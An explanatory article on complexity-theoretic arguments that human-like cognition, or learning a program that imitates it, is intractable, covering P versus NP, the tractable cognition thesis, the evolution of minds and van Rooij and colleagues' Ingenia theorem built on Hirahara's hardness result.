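# Complexity-theoretic impossibility arguments about cognition and what they show for AI risk

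## What does it mean to call a problem intractable?

Complexity-theoretic impossibility arguments about cognition are arguments that human-like thinking, or building a machine capable of it, would take more computation than anyone could ever supply. They rest on computational complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory a computer needs to solve different kinds of problems. The best-known case is the Ingenia Theorem, which the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues published in 2024 and which the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy disputes in a 2026 reply. A sound argument of this kind would bear directly on AI risk, since many forecasts of danger are based on the expectation that machines will match people at most mental work. The key term in these arguments is "intractable", which has an exact meaning in complexity theory that is much narrower than the everyday one.

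### Problems, instances and running time

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with a variable input, and an instance is that question with one particular input. For example, "Is 91 prime?" is an instance of the problem "Is this number prime?"

The standard example is a problem called 3-SAT. Its input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The formula is a string of clauses joined by "and", and each clause joins up to three variables, or their negations, by "or". The question is whether some setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Take this one, where ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

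$$(x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_3 \lor x_4) \land (\lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3 \lor \lnot x_4)$$

Setting $x_1$ and $x_3$ to true and the other two to false satisfies every clause. If only $x_1$ is true, the second clause fails.

Four variables allow 16 settings, which anyone can try on paper. Each additional variable doubles the number of settings, so 100 variables allow $2^{100}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. A machine that does $10^{18}$ steps a second, the speed of an exascale supercomputer, would take about 40,000 years to try them all at one step per setting.

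In 1998 Ramamohan Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane proposed a faster method than trying every combination of values. It goes through the variables in random order. If a few clauses already force a variable's value, the method sets the variable to that value; otherwise it tosses a coin. If the run ends without a solution, the method starts again. Jiang and Cai (2026) explain in *A Better Analysis For PPSZ For 3-SAT* that each forced variable halves the number of runs needed. In a formula with exactly one solution, the clauses force at least about 61 percent of the variables on average. That leaves about $0.386n$ coin tosses for $n$ variables, so the method needs roughly $2^{0.386n}$ runs, or $1.307^n$. Hertli (2011) extended the bound to formulas with any number of solutions in *3-SAT Faster and Simpler*.

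If we ignore the modest amount of computation in each run, $1.307^n$ steps for 100 variables take less than half a microsecond on the same machine, down from 40,000 years. At 300 variables, however, the same method needs about 2.4 billion years, because tripling the number of variables cubes the number of steps. Better hardware would not help much, since a machine a thousand times faster could handle only about 26 more variables in the same time.

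Complexity theorists classify methods by how their running time grows with the size of the input. A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Tripling the input size of an $n^3$ method multiplies its steps by 27, whatever the original size. A problem is tractable if some polynomial-time method solves it, and intractable if none does. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, gives the main reasons for drawing the line there. The line stays in the same place under almost any change in the details of the machine or the encoding of the input, and a polynomial-time method that calls another as a subroutine still runs in polynomial time.

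### P, NP and reductions

The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. The class NP contains the problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, even if they are very hard to find. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial". 3-SAT is in NP because a computer can quickly check whether a proposed setting satisfies every clause. Sudoku solutions can be checked quickly too. Every problem in P is also in NP, but whether the two classes are equal is an open question. If they are, every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

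What ties the problems in NP together is the reduction, a procedure showing that a fast method for one problem would give a fast method for another. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, use a classic one, which turns formulas with clauses of any length into 3-SAT formulas. Suppose a clause reads $a \lor b \lor c \lor d$, one item too long. Introduce a new variable $p$ to stand for "$a$ or $b$", and pin it down with three short clauses:

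$$(\lnot a \lor p) \land (\lnot b \lor p) \land (a \lor b \lor \lnot p)$$

We do the same with $q$ for "$c$ or $d$" and with $r$ for "$p$ or $q$", and then add a clause that requires $r$ to be true. The new formula has a solution exactly when the old one does, and is longer only by a constant factor. So a fast method for 3-SAT would also give a fast method for the more general problem.

To show that a new problem is hard, one translates instances of a problem already known to be hard, such as 3-SAT, into instances of the new problem. Translating in the opposite direction, from the new problem to 3-SAT, would show only that the new problem is no harder than 3-SAT.

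A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in this way, which makes it at least as hard as any of them. 3-SAT is both NP-hard and in NP, which makes it NP-complete. Finding a large clique, a group of people in a network who are all friends with one another, is also NP-complete. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 mutual friends on Facebook. He puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. If any one of them can be solved in polynomial time, they all can.

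Learning methods use randomness, so we also need the class BPP. It contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it may toss coins, provided that on every input it errs with probability at most one third. A majority vote over a thousand runs brings that error rate below one in a billion billion. The coin-tossing method for 3-SAT does not put that problem in BPP, because the number of runs it needs grows exponentially. Most theorists believe that no randomised polynomial-time method for 3-SAT exists, which they write as NP ⊄ BPP. This assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because an ordinary method is a randomised one that never tosses a coin.

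### What an NP-hardness result leaves open

An NP-hardness result is about how running time grows with input size. No single formula is NP-hard, however long it is, because its answer is either yes or no and there is a program that simply prints the right one. Growth rates can also mislead at sizes people care about. On the machine above, a polynomial method that needs $n^{10}$ steps would take 100 seconds at 100 variables, where the exponential method takes a fraction of a microsecond. The polynomial method becomes faster only just short of 200 variables. By 300 it needs 68 days against 2.4 billion years, so theorists have reason to prefer polynomial methods. A starker case is the refutation, in October 2026, of the conjecture that 3-SAT needs exponential time. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's new algorithm is plain exhaustive search on every input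 that fits in any computer's memory.

This limit matters more for minds than for formulas, because a formula can be arbitrarily long, but a brain has a roughly fixed size and every conversation ends. In the Turing test, a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging typed messages. Aaronson doubts whether it even makes sense to extend the test to arbitrarily long exchanges. Anyone who calls a mental task NP-hard has to say what input grows, and why the inputs people face are already large enough for the growth to matter.

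The result also concerns the worst inputs. If P ≠ NP, then every polynomial-time method for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but those may not be formulas that anyone meets in practice. For example, if every clause contains at least one variable without a "not", setting every variable to true satisfies the formula, however many variables it has. Fortnow accepts that P ≠ NP could be true while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the cases people care about. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he goes further and says that, apart from code-breaking, examples of real-world problems that still need P = NP are running out. Hardness on typical inputs, called average-case hardness, is a separate claim that needs its own proof.

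All of this rests on a conjecture, since nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, let alone that NP ⊄ BPP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch gives two reasons for believing that P ≠ NP, though he calls neither a proof. The first is that many people have looked for a fast method for satisfiability and failed. The second, which he considers stronger, is that such a method would make every other problem in NP fast to solve as well. He wrote this list two years before he posted it, along with similar lists for two conjectures about problems that already have polynomial-time methods. One problem, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and the other is to find the shortest paths through a network. For those conjectures he could offer only the long record of failed attempts, and both were refuted in October 2026. Such a record is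 therefore weaker evidence than it seemed, but the second reason for believing that P ≠ NP still stands.

A proof that P ≠ NP does not seem close. It would have to show that every possible efficient method fails, including methods nobody has thought of. According to Aaronson, theorists have shown that whole families of proof techniques cannot do this. After a journal published a supposed proof, Allender and Williams (2026) objected in *Comment on “SAT requires exhaustive search”* that it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms, which is where one would expect such a proof to go wrong. Fortnow wrote in December 2026 that he believes P ≠ NP but does not expect people or machines to prove it in his lifetime.

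In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) uses the lack of a proof that P ≠ NP to argue against the sceptics. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. Suppose that producing such creatures is intractable if P ≠ NP. Then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened here, and Guerzhoy thinks it more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such an unlikely event. This argument seems too quick, because evolution did not have to solve every instance of a problem at every size. It may have had to solve only one instance of moderate size that happened to be easy, and NP-hardness allows for that.

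### Five ways to say that a machine cannot do it

Guerzhoy's paper is mainly an attempt to sort out the different things someone might mean by saying that a language model will never write as people do. He distinguishes five claims about autoregressive language models, which write text piece by piece, predicting each piece from those before it.

The boldest claim is that human-level language is not computable, so no computer could produce it however long it ran. A weaker claim is that it is computable but not tractable. Guerzhoy says that the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument from the frame problem (roughly, the problem of working out which of one's beliefs a change in the world leaves untouched) "may be" of this kind. He hedges because Fodor does not claim that people always solve the problem exactly. A third claim is that even if an efficient program exists, it is not learnable, meaning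 that training could not find it from a feasible amount of data. Van Rooij and colleagues make a claim of this third kind.

Of the other two claims, one is that language models cannot represent what human-level language requires. Guerzhoy reads the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, as a comparison with older models that choose each word based on a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model cannot add two arbitrary whole numbers, however it is trained. The other claim is that human-level language is not a computation at all. If so, it makes no sense to ask how long computing it would take.

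Guerzhoy sorts sceptical arguments and finds that a surprising number are ultimately about learnability, even when the people making them seem to mean something stronger. He reasons that large enough neural networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. If a critic says that language models lack a model of the world, for example, the remaining question is whether training on text would produce one.

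Complexity theory deals with tractability and learnability, and two well-known impossibility arguments fall outside it. Roger Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that human mathematicians can see truths that no machine following fixed rules could establish. His claim is about what machines can compute at all, even with unlimited time. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith call the brain a "complex system", and Rapaport (2023) explains in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* that they mean a system whose behaviour no mathematical model can predict. That definition does not concern running time.

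An argument about behaviour should concern resources and not computability. Aaronson supposes that two people exchange at most $10^{20}$ bits before one is satisfied that the other is conscious, which is a generous limit. A table could list every possible conversation up to that length and, next to each, what a given person would say next. The table would be far too large for the observable universe, but it is finite, so a computer could in principle follow it, and the behaviour is computable. Any obstacle to a machine that converses as people do must therefore be something like time, memory or the length of the program.

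Aaronson says one could then speculate that no program does essentially better than the table, in which case nobody could simulate a brain within the resources of the universe. He knows of no compelling evidence for this and sees little hope of proving it, since nobody can prove even P ≠ NP. The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to him that an efficient program might instead exist but take exponential resources to find, so that people could never build one even though they are themselves examples of it.

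## Is human thinking itself intractable?

The older impossibility arguments were about thinking itself, not learning from data. Philosophers and computer scientists noticed that several leading theories of the mind describe tasks no brain could finish in time.

### Where the exponential comes from

Fodor's argument from the frame problem is the best known. In his version, any belief may turn out to be relevant to any other. A chess player trying to work out why an opponent angrily left the room, for example, may need to think about the position on the board, a remark at lunch or the opponent's divorce. Nobody could list the relevant beliefs in advance. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024), the paper with the Ingenia Theorem, uses a similar example and treats this ability to apply arbitrary beliefs to arbitrary new problems as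 a key property of human intelligence.

Comparing a new belief with each old one would be quick, but it could miss contradictions, because a new belief can be compatible with each old belief individually and still contradict three of them taken together. A hundred beliefs have $2^{100}$ subsets, which is also the number of possible settings of 100 variables in 3-SAT. That number alone does not prove that every method is slow, but a reduction from 3-SAT shows that checking beliefs for consistency is NP-hard. If we treat each clause of a 3-SAT formula as a belief, the beliefs are consistent exactly when the formula has a solution.

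According to *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020), Fodor argued that a mind can keep its reasoning manageable only by dividing the work among modules, each with access to limited information. He did not believe that all thinking could work that way.

The computer scientist John Tsotsos made a comparable case about vision around 1990. If someone searches an image for an object without using any knowledge of what it looks like, any subset of the pixels might be the object, and even a 10-by-10-pixel image has as many subsets as the hundred beliefs. Van Rooij (2003) reports in her dissertation, *Tractable Cognition*, that Tsotsos found visual search in this general form to be NP-complete.

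Exponential growth is easiest to see in Bayesian inference, a common model of how people revise their beliefs in light of evidence. Van Rooij (2018) lists it among purportedly intractable theories of the mind, based on a 1990 result by Gregory Cooper. The model represents beliefs as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of values of its direct causes. The direct way to find the probability that it rained, given that the grass is wet, is to add up the probabilities of all the ways the unobserved variables could have turned out. With $n$ yes-or-no variables, the sum can have up to $2^n$ terms.

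Cooper showed that no exact method can be fast on every network unless P = NP. The idea is to build a network out of a 3-SAT formula. Take the formula with four variables and three clauses from the previous section:

- Make each of the four variables a fair coin toss.
- Add a variable for each clause, which is true exactly when the coins satisfy that clause.
- Join the clauses two at a time with "and" variables, so that the last one is true exactly when all three clauses are.

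Each clause rules out two of the 16 settings, and no setting violates two clauses. Ten settings remain, so the last variable is true with probability 10/16, or 0.625. If the formula had no solution, the probability would be zero. No table in the network has more than eight rows, and a formula with $m$ clauses needs only $2m-1$ variables besides the coins. A fast method for exact inference would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

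### The tractable cognition thesis

People nevertheless revise their beliefs and find their keys, often within seconds. Marcello Frixione in 2001 and van Rooij in a 2008 article turned this observation into a constraint on theories. Their tractable cognition thesis is that the functions human minds compute must be tractable, because brains compute them. Applied to a particular theory, the argument goes like this:

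1. According to the theory, people exercise some mental capacity by computing a certain function.
2. People do exercise that capacity, in a realistic time and with the limited resources of a brain.
3. That function is intractable.
4. Nothing physical can compute an intractable function in a realistic time over the whole range of inputs that the theory covers.
5. So people do not compute that function over that whole range, and the theory is wrong or incomplete.

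The line between tractable and intractable is the same for almost any machine, and van Rooij counts neural networks among them, so the fourth premise is hard to escape by pointing out that brains are very different from computers. Parallel processing does not help much. If all of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons worked on a $2^n$ search at once, they could handle only about 36 more yes-or-no variables than one neuron could in the same time.

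The premise's claim about the whole range of inputs is weaker. An NP-hard problem can still be easy on small or typical inputs, so a theory can survive if people only meet inputs of that kind, but it is incomplete until it specifies which inputs those are. Van Rooij and Baggio make this point in *Theory Before the Test* (2021), where they call an intractable theory "underconstrained". In one of their examples, an animal plans a route between feeding sites. The planning problem becomes tractable if the animal can consider at most five sites, and researchers can test this restriction because the animal's performance should break down with a sixth.

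Tsotsos repaired his own theory in the same way. He kept the model of vision but added that knowledge of the target narrows the search, so someone looking for a red mug can ignore most of the image. The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater instead rejected logic-based theories of everyday reasoning because checking consistency is NP-hard. Van Rooij points out that Bayesian inference, which they adopted in its place, has the same problem.

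If the thesis is right, the older arguments are no obstacle to AI. If brains can compute a function in polynomial time, an ordinary computer can too. Van Rooij and colleagues (2024) explicitly allow for this, since their proof is meant to hold even if every computation in the human mind is tractable. But the thesis doesn't show how to find the right program.

### Exponential cost in a small quantity

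Frixione took "tractable" to mean solvable in polynomial time. In her dissertation, van Rooij argues that this is too strict, because the exponential part of a running time sometimes depends on only one aspect of the input. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable for a quantity $k$ if some method solves it in time

$$f(k) \cdot n^{c}$$

where $n$ is the input size, $c$ is a constant and $f$ can grow as fast as it likes. If $k$ stays small, $n$ can be large.

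Her main example is a problem called Vertex Cover. In a town with $n$ street junctions and $k$ guards, the problem is to decide whether the guards can stand at junctions so that every street has a guard on at least one end. With 100 junctions and 10 guards, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ placements, and a slow machine that checks 10,000 of them a second would need about 55 years. With 1,000 junctions and the same 10 guards, it would need more than 800 billion years.

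A much faster method starts with any unguarded street. At least one of its two ends must get a guard, so the method tries each end in turn, then does the same with the next unguarded street. Each choice uses one of the $k$ guards, so every sequence of choices ends after at most $k$ choices, and there are at most $2^k$ sequences. The running time is proportional to $2^k n$. At 10,000 steps a second, this takes about 10 seconds for 100 junctions and under two minutes for 1,000.

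A small $k$ does not make every problem tractable. In a similar-looking problem called Dominating Set, every junction must either have a guard or be next to a junction that has one. The trick no longer works here, because a junction can have any number of neighbours and each is a separate option for placing a guard. Theorists believe that no method for this problem confines the exponential growth in running time to the number of guards.

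Van Rooij therefore proposes a relaxed version of the tractable cognition thesis, on which minds compute functions whose computation time grows exponentially only with quantities that stay small in practice. For exact Bayesian inference, one such quantity is the network's treewidth, a measure of how tangled its connections are. In a simple chain of causes, the treewidth is one, and inference takes time proportional to the length of the chain. If any belief may bear on any other, however, the treewidth is large, so whether the relaxed thesis answers Fodor's worry depends partly on the empirical question of how densely people's beliefs are connected.

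The relaxed thesis can also be made to fit almost anything, because every problem in NP is fixed-parameter tractable if $k$ is the size of the whole input, as van Rooij acknowledges. A theorist therefore has to say what $k$ measures and show that it stays small. For example, van Rooij, Evans and colleagues found in *Identifying Sources of Intractability in Cognitive Models* that a standard model of analogy-making is tractable if the analogy matches only a few objects. A student thesis, *Why is a raven like a writing desk?*, predicts from this that people should find good analogies quickly when there are few objects to match and do worse as the number grows. Evidence from other areas is mostly favourable. The chapter *Tractability and the computational mind* describes several cases where the polynomial version of the thesis fails and the relaxed version holds, but also a case of social reasoning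 where the problems people find difficult are not the ones that complexity theory ranks as hard.

### How hard is it to evolve a good mind?

Many psychologists explain the speed of thought by saying that people use mental shortcuts suited to their environment. Rich and colleagues examine three such theories. In the resource-rational theory, people make the best decisions they can, given the time and effort that thinking takes. In the adaptive toolbox theory, they use simple rules of thumb that work well enough in the right situations. In the massive modularity theory, the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. All three theories depend on evolution having matched the shortcuts to the environment, and Rich and colleagues ask how hard that matching is.

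They state it as a computational problem. The input lists the situations $s$ that a creature may face, what it perceives in each, $p(s)$, and a score $m$ between 0 and 1 for whatever it might do there. The task is to find a mental architecture $C$ of a given type whose average score over all the situations $S$ reaches some threshold:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} m\big(C(p(s)),\, s\big) \ge v_{\min}$$

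The architecture must also stay within a resource limit. The threshold can require perfect behaviour or only behaviour that is good enough.

Rich and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for each of the three theories. They reduce from Exact Cover by 3-Sets, the problem of deciding whether one can choose teams from a list of possible three-person teams so that everybody is on exactly one. In the toolbox version of the adaptation problem, the creature's rules may use only a few bits of what it perceives, and solving it requires finding which bits to use and what to do with them.

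They also consider the classical rational mind, which compares all its options and takes the one with the highest expected value. Such a mind is intractable to run, but they prove that it is tractable to evolve, because a program for exhaustive search is short and stays the same in every environment. The proof makes the generous assumption that the creature isn't penalized for the time it takes to think, whereas a real animal of this type would starve before it reached a decision. They grant that its evolution may have been impossible for other reasons. They argue that the three rival theories move the hard computation from the mind to evolution without making it any easier.

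Evolution works by random mutation, but a randomised search that runs in polynomial time cannot reliably solve NP-hard problems either, on the usual assumption that NP ⊄ BPP. Rich and colleagues add that the same limit applies to cultural evolution.

The theorem is about methods that succeed in every possible environment, including artificial ones built out of team-selection puzzles. Natural selection only had to cope with the environments on Earth, so the theorem does not show that minds like ours were unlikely to evolve. Rich and colleagues suspect that the world is "friendly" and tends to present tasks that can be solved, though they do not count this as an explanation yet. Their tentative guess is that minds put together many of their own strategies rather than getting them all from evolution. Their result is a good objection to anyone who says that evolution solved the problem without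 explaining how.

### P = NP, or a lucky planet?

Guerzhoy argues that either P = NP or our existence was an exponentially unlikely event. This argument requires a stronger premise than anything Rich and colleagues prove. Of the two options, he would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP, since such doubts are only "somewhat uncommon" among theorists. One way out of the dilemma is that the instance of the problem was easy, and a friendly world would supply such an instance. Even if we accept his premise, the argument has two further weaknesses.

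Giving up the assumption that P ≠ NP would not explain how natural selection succeeded in producing us. If P = NP, fast methods would exist for every problem in NP, but mutation and selection need not be among them and might be as slow as ever.

The other is that a very unlikely event may be less of a problem than it sounds. Guerzhoy mentions a possible selection effect but does not pursue it. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine it in detail in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* They imagine that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life ever produces human-level intelligence. Every civilisation would still find that its own planet had done so, because the other planets would have no one to notice the failure. Whether our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves easily depends on how one should reason about being an observer, which philosophers dispute.

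Shulman and Bostrom explain the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. Someone wakes up, knows all this and finds that her room is one of the first ten. On the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the observers. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent of people are if it landed tails, so she should think heads a hundred times as likely as tails. On the self-indication assumption, her existence is also evidence that there are many observers. That makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before she looks at her room number, so after she looks, the two are equally likely.

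On the self-sampling assumption, if we compare ourselves only with other evolved intelligent beings, the fact that we evolved is no evidence of how hard it was. Luck can then explain our evolution, as long as the universe is large enough to contain a lucky planet, and we have no reason to doubt P ≠ NP. The self-indication assumption instead favours easy evolution over luck by a factor of $10^{1000}$, enough to overwhelm almost any biological evidence. Some would see this as a reason to reject the assumption, which also requires anyone who assigns even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us to become certain that there are. But even those who accept it can suppose that evolution faced an easy instance of the problem, so they do not need P = NP either.

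Under the self-sampling assumption, we can still learn from events that our existence did not require. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to develop memory and tool use, and crows and elephants did so separately. Observers had to find intelligence in their own ancestry but not anywhere else, so these cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a clever animal is not extremely hard. They do not settle how hard it was to get the first nervous system, or to get from a clever animal to a human.

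The timing of human evolution also provides evidence about how many improbable steps it required. A step is hard if it would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing $n$ hard steps in a time $t$ is proportional to $t^n$. Humans appeared when roughly 80 percent of Earth's habitable period had passed, if the oceans last another billion years or so. Among the planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it appears that early is therefore about $0.8^n$. This is 21 percent for seven hard steps, about 1 percent for 20, and two in ten billion for 100. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that our history cannot contain hundreds of hard steps, and that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The timing limits the number of hard steps but not how improbable each one was, because a single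 step with a chance of one in $10^{1000}$ would leave the same pattern as any other single hard step.

### From evolution to engineering

David Chalmers and Hans Moravec have both argued that if blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers can probably do it too. Moravec compares this to flight, which birds showed was possible long before people managed it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument assumes that whatever is not hard for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. They call the evolution of intelligence "non-hard" if it happens on most planets with life, even if it takes billions of years and a planet full of animals. Simulating that process would take far more computing power than anyone has. So even if luck played no part in evolution's success, that success does not show that the search is feasible for engineers.

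Engineers, however, do not have to search the way evolution did. Evolution was not directed at intelligence, much of it went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom expect that avoiding this waste would greatly reduce the effort needed, but they could not estimate by how much. Developers of language models can also use a vast record of writing by already evolved human minds, which natural selection could not. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem addresses this shortcut. They argue that even if a human mind is tractable to run, using samples of human behaviour to find a program that behaves like one is intractable.

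## What does the 2024 proof claim, and how does it work?

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, so they do not doubt that a program could behave as people do. Their theorem is about how hard it is to find such a program, and it applies even to programs that imitate people only crudely.

They wrote as cognitive scientists worried about their own field. They think many researchers slide from believing that the mind is a kind of computation to believing that engineers can build a mind, and then treat whatever the engineers build as an explanation of the mind. They call this "makeism" and find an early form of it in Herbert Simon, who announced in 1957 that machines that think, learn and create already existed. If building a mind is infeasible, makeism cannot work, and psychologists would do better to use computer science to test theories, as with the tractable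 cognition thesis.

### Dr. Ingenia's task

The proof begins with an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to train a human-like AI under ideal conditions. She can sample human behaviour at will, without errors or sampling bias, and can use any training method for free, including methods nobody has invented yet. Real developers, by contrast, train on text scraped from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or what prompted it. Van Rooij and colleagues reason that if the task is intractable even under Dr. Ingenia's conditions, it must be at least as hard for real developers.

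Each sample is a pair $(s, b)$ drawn from a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$, where $s$ is a situation and $b$ is something a person did in it. Both are strings of zeros and ones, with $n$ bits for the situation and $m$ bits for the behaviour. $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the subset that a person might do in situation $s$. Suppose someone has just been given a present and $m = 3$, which allows eight possible replies. If people might give two of the eight, a program that picks a reply at random will look human a quarter of the time.

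The formal problem, AI-by-Learning, is this. Given a number $K$ and a way of sampling from $\mathcal{D}$, find a program of length at most $K$ whose algorithm $A$ does better than chance. With probability at least $\delta(n)$, the algorithm must satisfy

$$\Pr_{s \sim \mathcal{D}_n}\big[A(s) \in B_s\big] \;\ge\; \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the chance level, which is a quarter in the example. $K$ is the memory available to store the program. $\delta(n)$ is the probability that the search for a program succeeds, and $\epsilon(n)$ is the margin by which a successful program has to beat chance. Both can be very small, as long as neither shrinks faster than $1/n^d$ for some fixed $d$. With $d = 2$ and situations of 100 bits, the search only has to succeed once in 10,000 attempts, and the program it finds only has to look human 25.01 percent of the time.

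Van Rooij and colleagues deliberately set the bar this low because a learner that imitated people well would clear it easily. If clearing it is intractable, then so is imitating people well. They also guarantee Dr. Ingenia that a suitable program of length at most $K$ exists. The quantity that grows is $n$, the number of bits needed to describe a situation. They concede that the problem may be solvable in practice when $n$ is small, but argue that $n$ is not small for real human situations.

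The definition measures only resemblance to people. A chess program would score badly on it if it beat every grandmaster with moves no human would consider. Van Rooij and colleagues write "human(-like or -level)" throughout, but they formalize only "human-like". Human-level AI performs tasks as well as people do, by whatever means, and it is the target that matters for most questions about AI risk.

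### Perfect-vs-Chance

To show that AI-by-Learning is hard, van Rooij and colleagues reduce another problem to it, called Perfect-vs-Chance, which they describe as "somewhat unnatural" and unconnected to human cognition. Its input is a number $k$ and a way of sampling pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ has $n$ bits and $y$ is a single bit. The question is how well a short program can predict $y$ from $x$, and the input comes with a promise that one of two extreme cases holds:

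- **Perfect:** some efficient program $M$ of size at most $k$ is always right, so $\Pr[M(x) = y] = 1$.
- **Chance:** every program $M$ of size at most $k$ is barely better than a coin toss, so $\Pr[M(x) = y] \le \frac{1}{2} + 2^{-n^{1-c}}$, where $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

With $c = \frac{1}{2}$ and 10,000 bits of input, the extra term is $2^{-100}$, far too small to detect by sampling.

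Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that telling perfection from guesswork is NP-hard, although it seems that it should be easy because nothing lies between the two. The paper answered a question Ko had raised around 1990, whether learning efficient programs is NP-hard. Ko had also shown that the great majority of the field's proof techniques could not establish that it is.

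Hirahara's proof uses secret sharing, a way of dividing a secret among several people so that only certain groups can recover it. In a simplified version, a bank has 20 employees, opening the vault requires several tasks, and each employee knows how to do five of them. A group can open the vault if every task is known by at least one member. Deciding whether some group of a given size can open the vault is NP-hard if the bank can be arbitrarily large.

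We can turn the bank into a source of samples. For each sample, we toss a coin to get a secret bit and split it into pieces, one bit per task. We choose every piece except the last at random, then set the last so that the number of 1s among the pieces is odd exactly when the secret is 1. Someone missing even one piece knows nothing about the secret. We give each employee the pieces for the tasks they know, locked with that employee's key, a random string of 1,000 bits that stays the same from sample to sample. The input $x$ consists of all the locked pieces, and the correct output $y$ is the secret.

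To lock a piece, you draw a new random 1,000-bit string and write it next to the piece, where everyone can see it. You then count the positions where this string and the key both have a 1, and flip the piece if the count is odd. Anyone with the key can repeat the count and undo the flip. To everyone else, the locked piece looks random.

Now suppose that some group of three employees can open the vault. A program that stores their three keys needs 3,000 bits, plus a few for instructions. It can unlock a piece for every task, so it gets the secret right every time. If no group of fewer than ten can open the vault, a program of about 3,000 bits has room for only about three keys, so it always lacks a piece and has to guess. The difficult part of Hirahara's proof is to show that, in this second case, no short program can do better than guessing by storing fragments of many keys. Hirahara's actual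 rules for who can open the vault are more complicated, because the proof needs it to be NP-hard even to tell whether a small group is enough or every successful group is many times larger.

The construction draws the keys at random, so it is a randomised reduction. A fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance would therefore give a fast randomised method for every problem in NP. This proves that Perfect-vs-Chance is infeasible only under the assumption that NP ⊄ BPP, although Van Rooij and colleagues sometimes call the problem "provably" infeasible.

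### Why the size limit matters

The proof relies heavily on the limit on the program's length. Each output in the bank example depends only on whether the number of 1s in a fixed selection of the input's bits is odd or even. A learner can find a suitable selection by solving a system of linear equations, one for each sample, which computers do quickly. The resulting program would predict the secret very well, but it would be long. With 20 employees, five pieces each and 1,001 bits per locked piece, the input has 100,100 bits, and the program has to record for each bit whether it is in the selection. Finding some program that fits the data is easy, as Hirahara notes, but deciding whether a short one exists is NP-hard.

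Van Rooij and colleagues compare $K$ to computer memory and point out that Dr. Ingenia can always buy more. A little more would not help, because Hirahara's theorem also covers programs that exceed the limit by a factor that grows with $n$ more slowly than any fixed power of $n$, however long those programs run. But an engineer with room for 100,000 bits would have no trouble with the bank example. The theorem applies to engineers whose memory is not much larger than the shortest program that would do the job, and nobody knows how the memory of a modern data centre compares with the shortest program that behaves like a person.

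Researchers have long tried, mostly unsuccessfully, to prove NP-hardness without such a tight limit. Leslie Valiant raised the possibility in the 1984 paper that founded the mathematical theory of learning. According to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025), the connection "remains elusive", and Applebaum, Barak and Xiao found a reason for this in 2008. They showed that if certain standard kinds of reduction could prove the connection, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to one of its lower levels. The hierarchy is a series of ever larger complexity classes built on top of NP, and most theorists consider such a collapse very unlikely.

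Van Rooij and colleagues could drop the tight limit on $K$ by making a different assumption. Valiant already knew that if secure cryptography exists, learning is intractable even for learners that can use any efficient program. A learner that could pick up every efficiently computable pattern from examples could also pick up the pattern in an encrypted message. So a theorem much like theirs holds with a generous $K$, but it depends on the security of codes instead of NP ⊄ BPP. That assumption is stronger because it requires typical messages to be hard to decode, not just the hardest ones.

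### The reduction

The remaining step is the one that van Rooij and colleagues contributed. Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that someone has a fast learner for AI-by-Learning. We can use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each input $x$ as a situation and the bit $y$ as the human-like behaviour in that situation, so that there are two possible behaviours and the chance level is one half. Then:

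1. Set $K = k$, let the learner draw its samples from the given distribution, and collect the program it produces.
2. Test that program on fresh samples and record how often it is right.
3. Do this many times, starting the learner afresh each time.
4. Keep the program with the best score.
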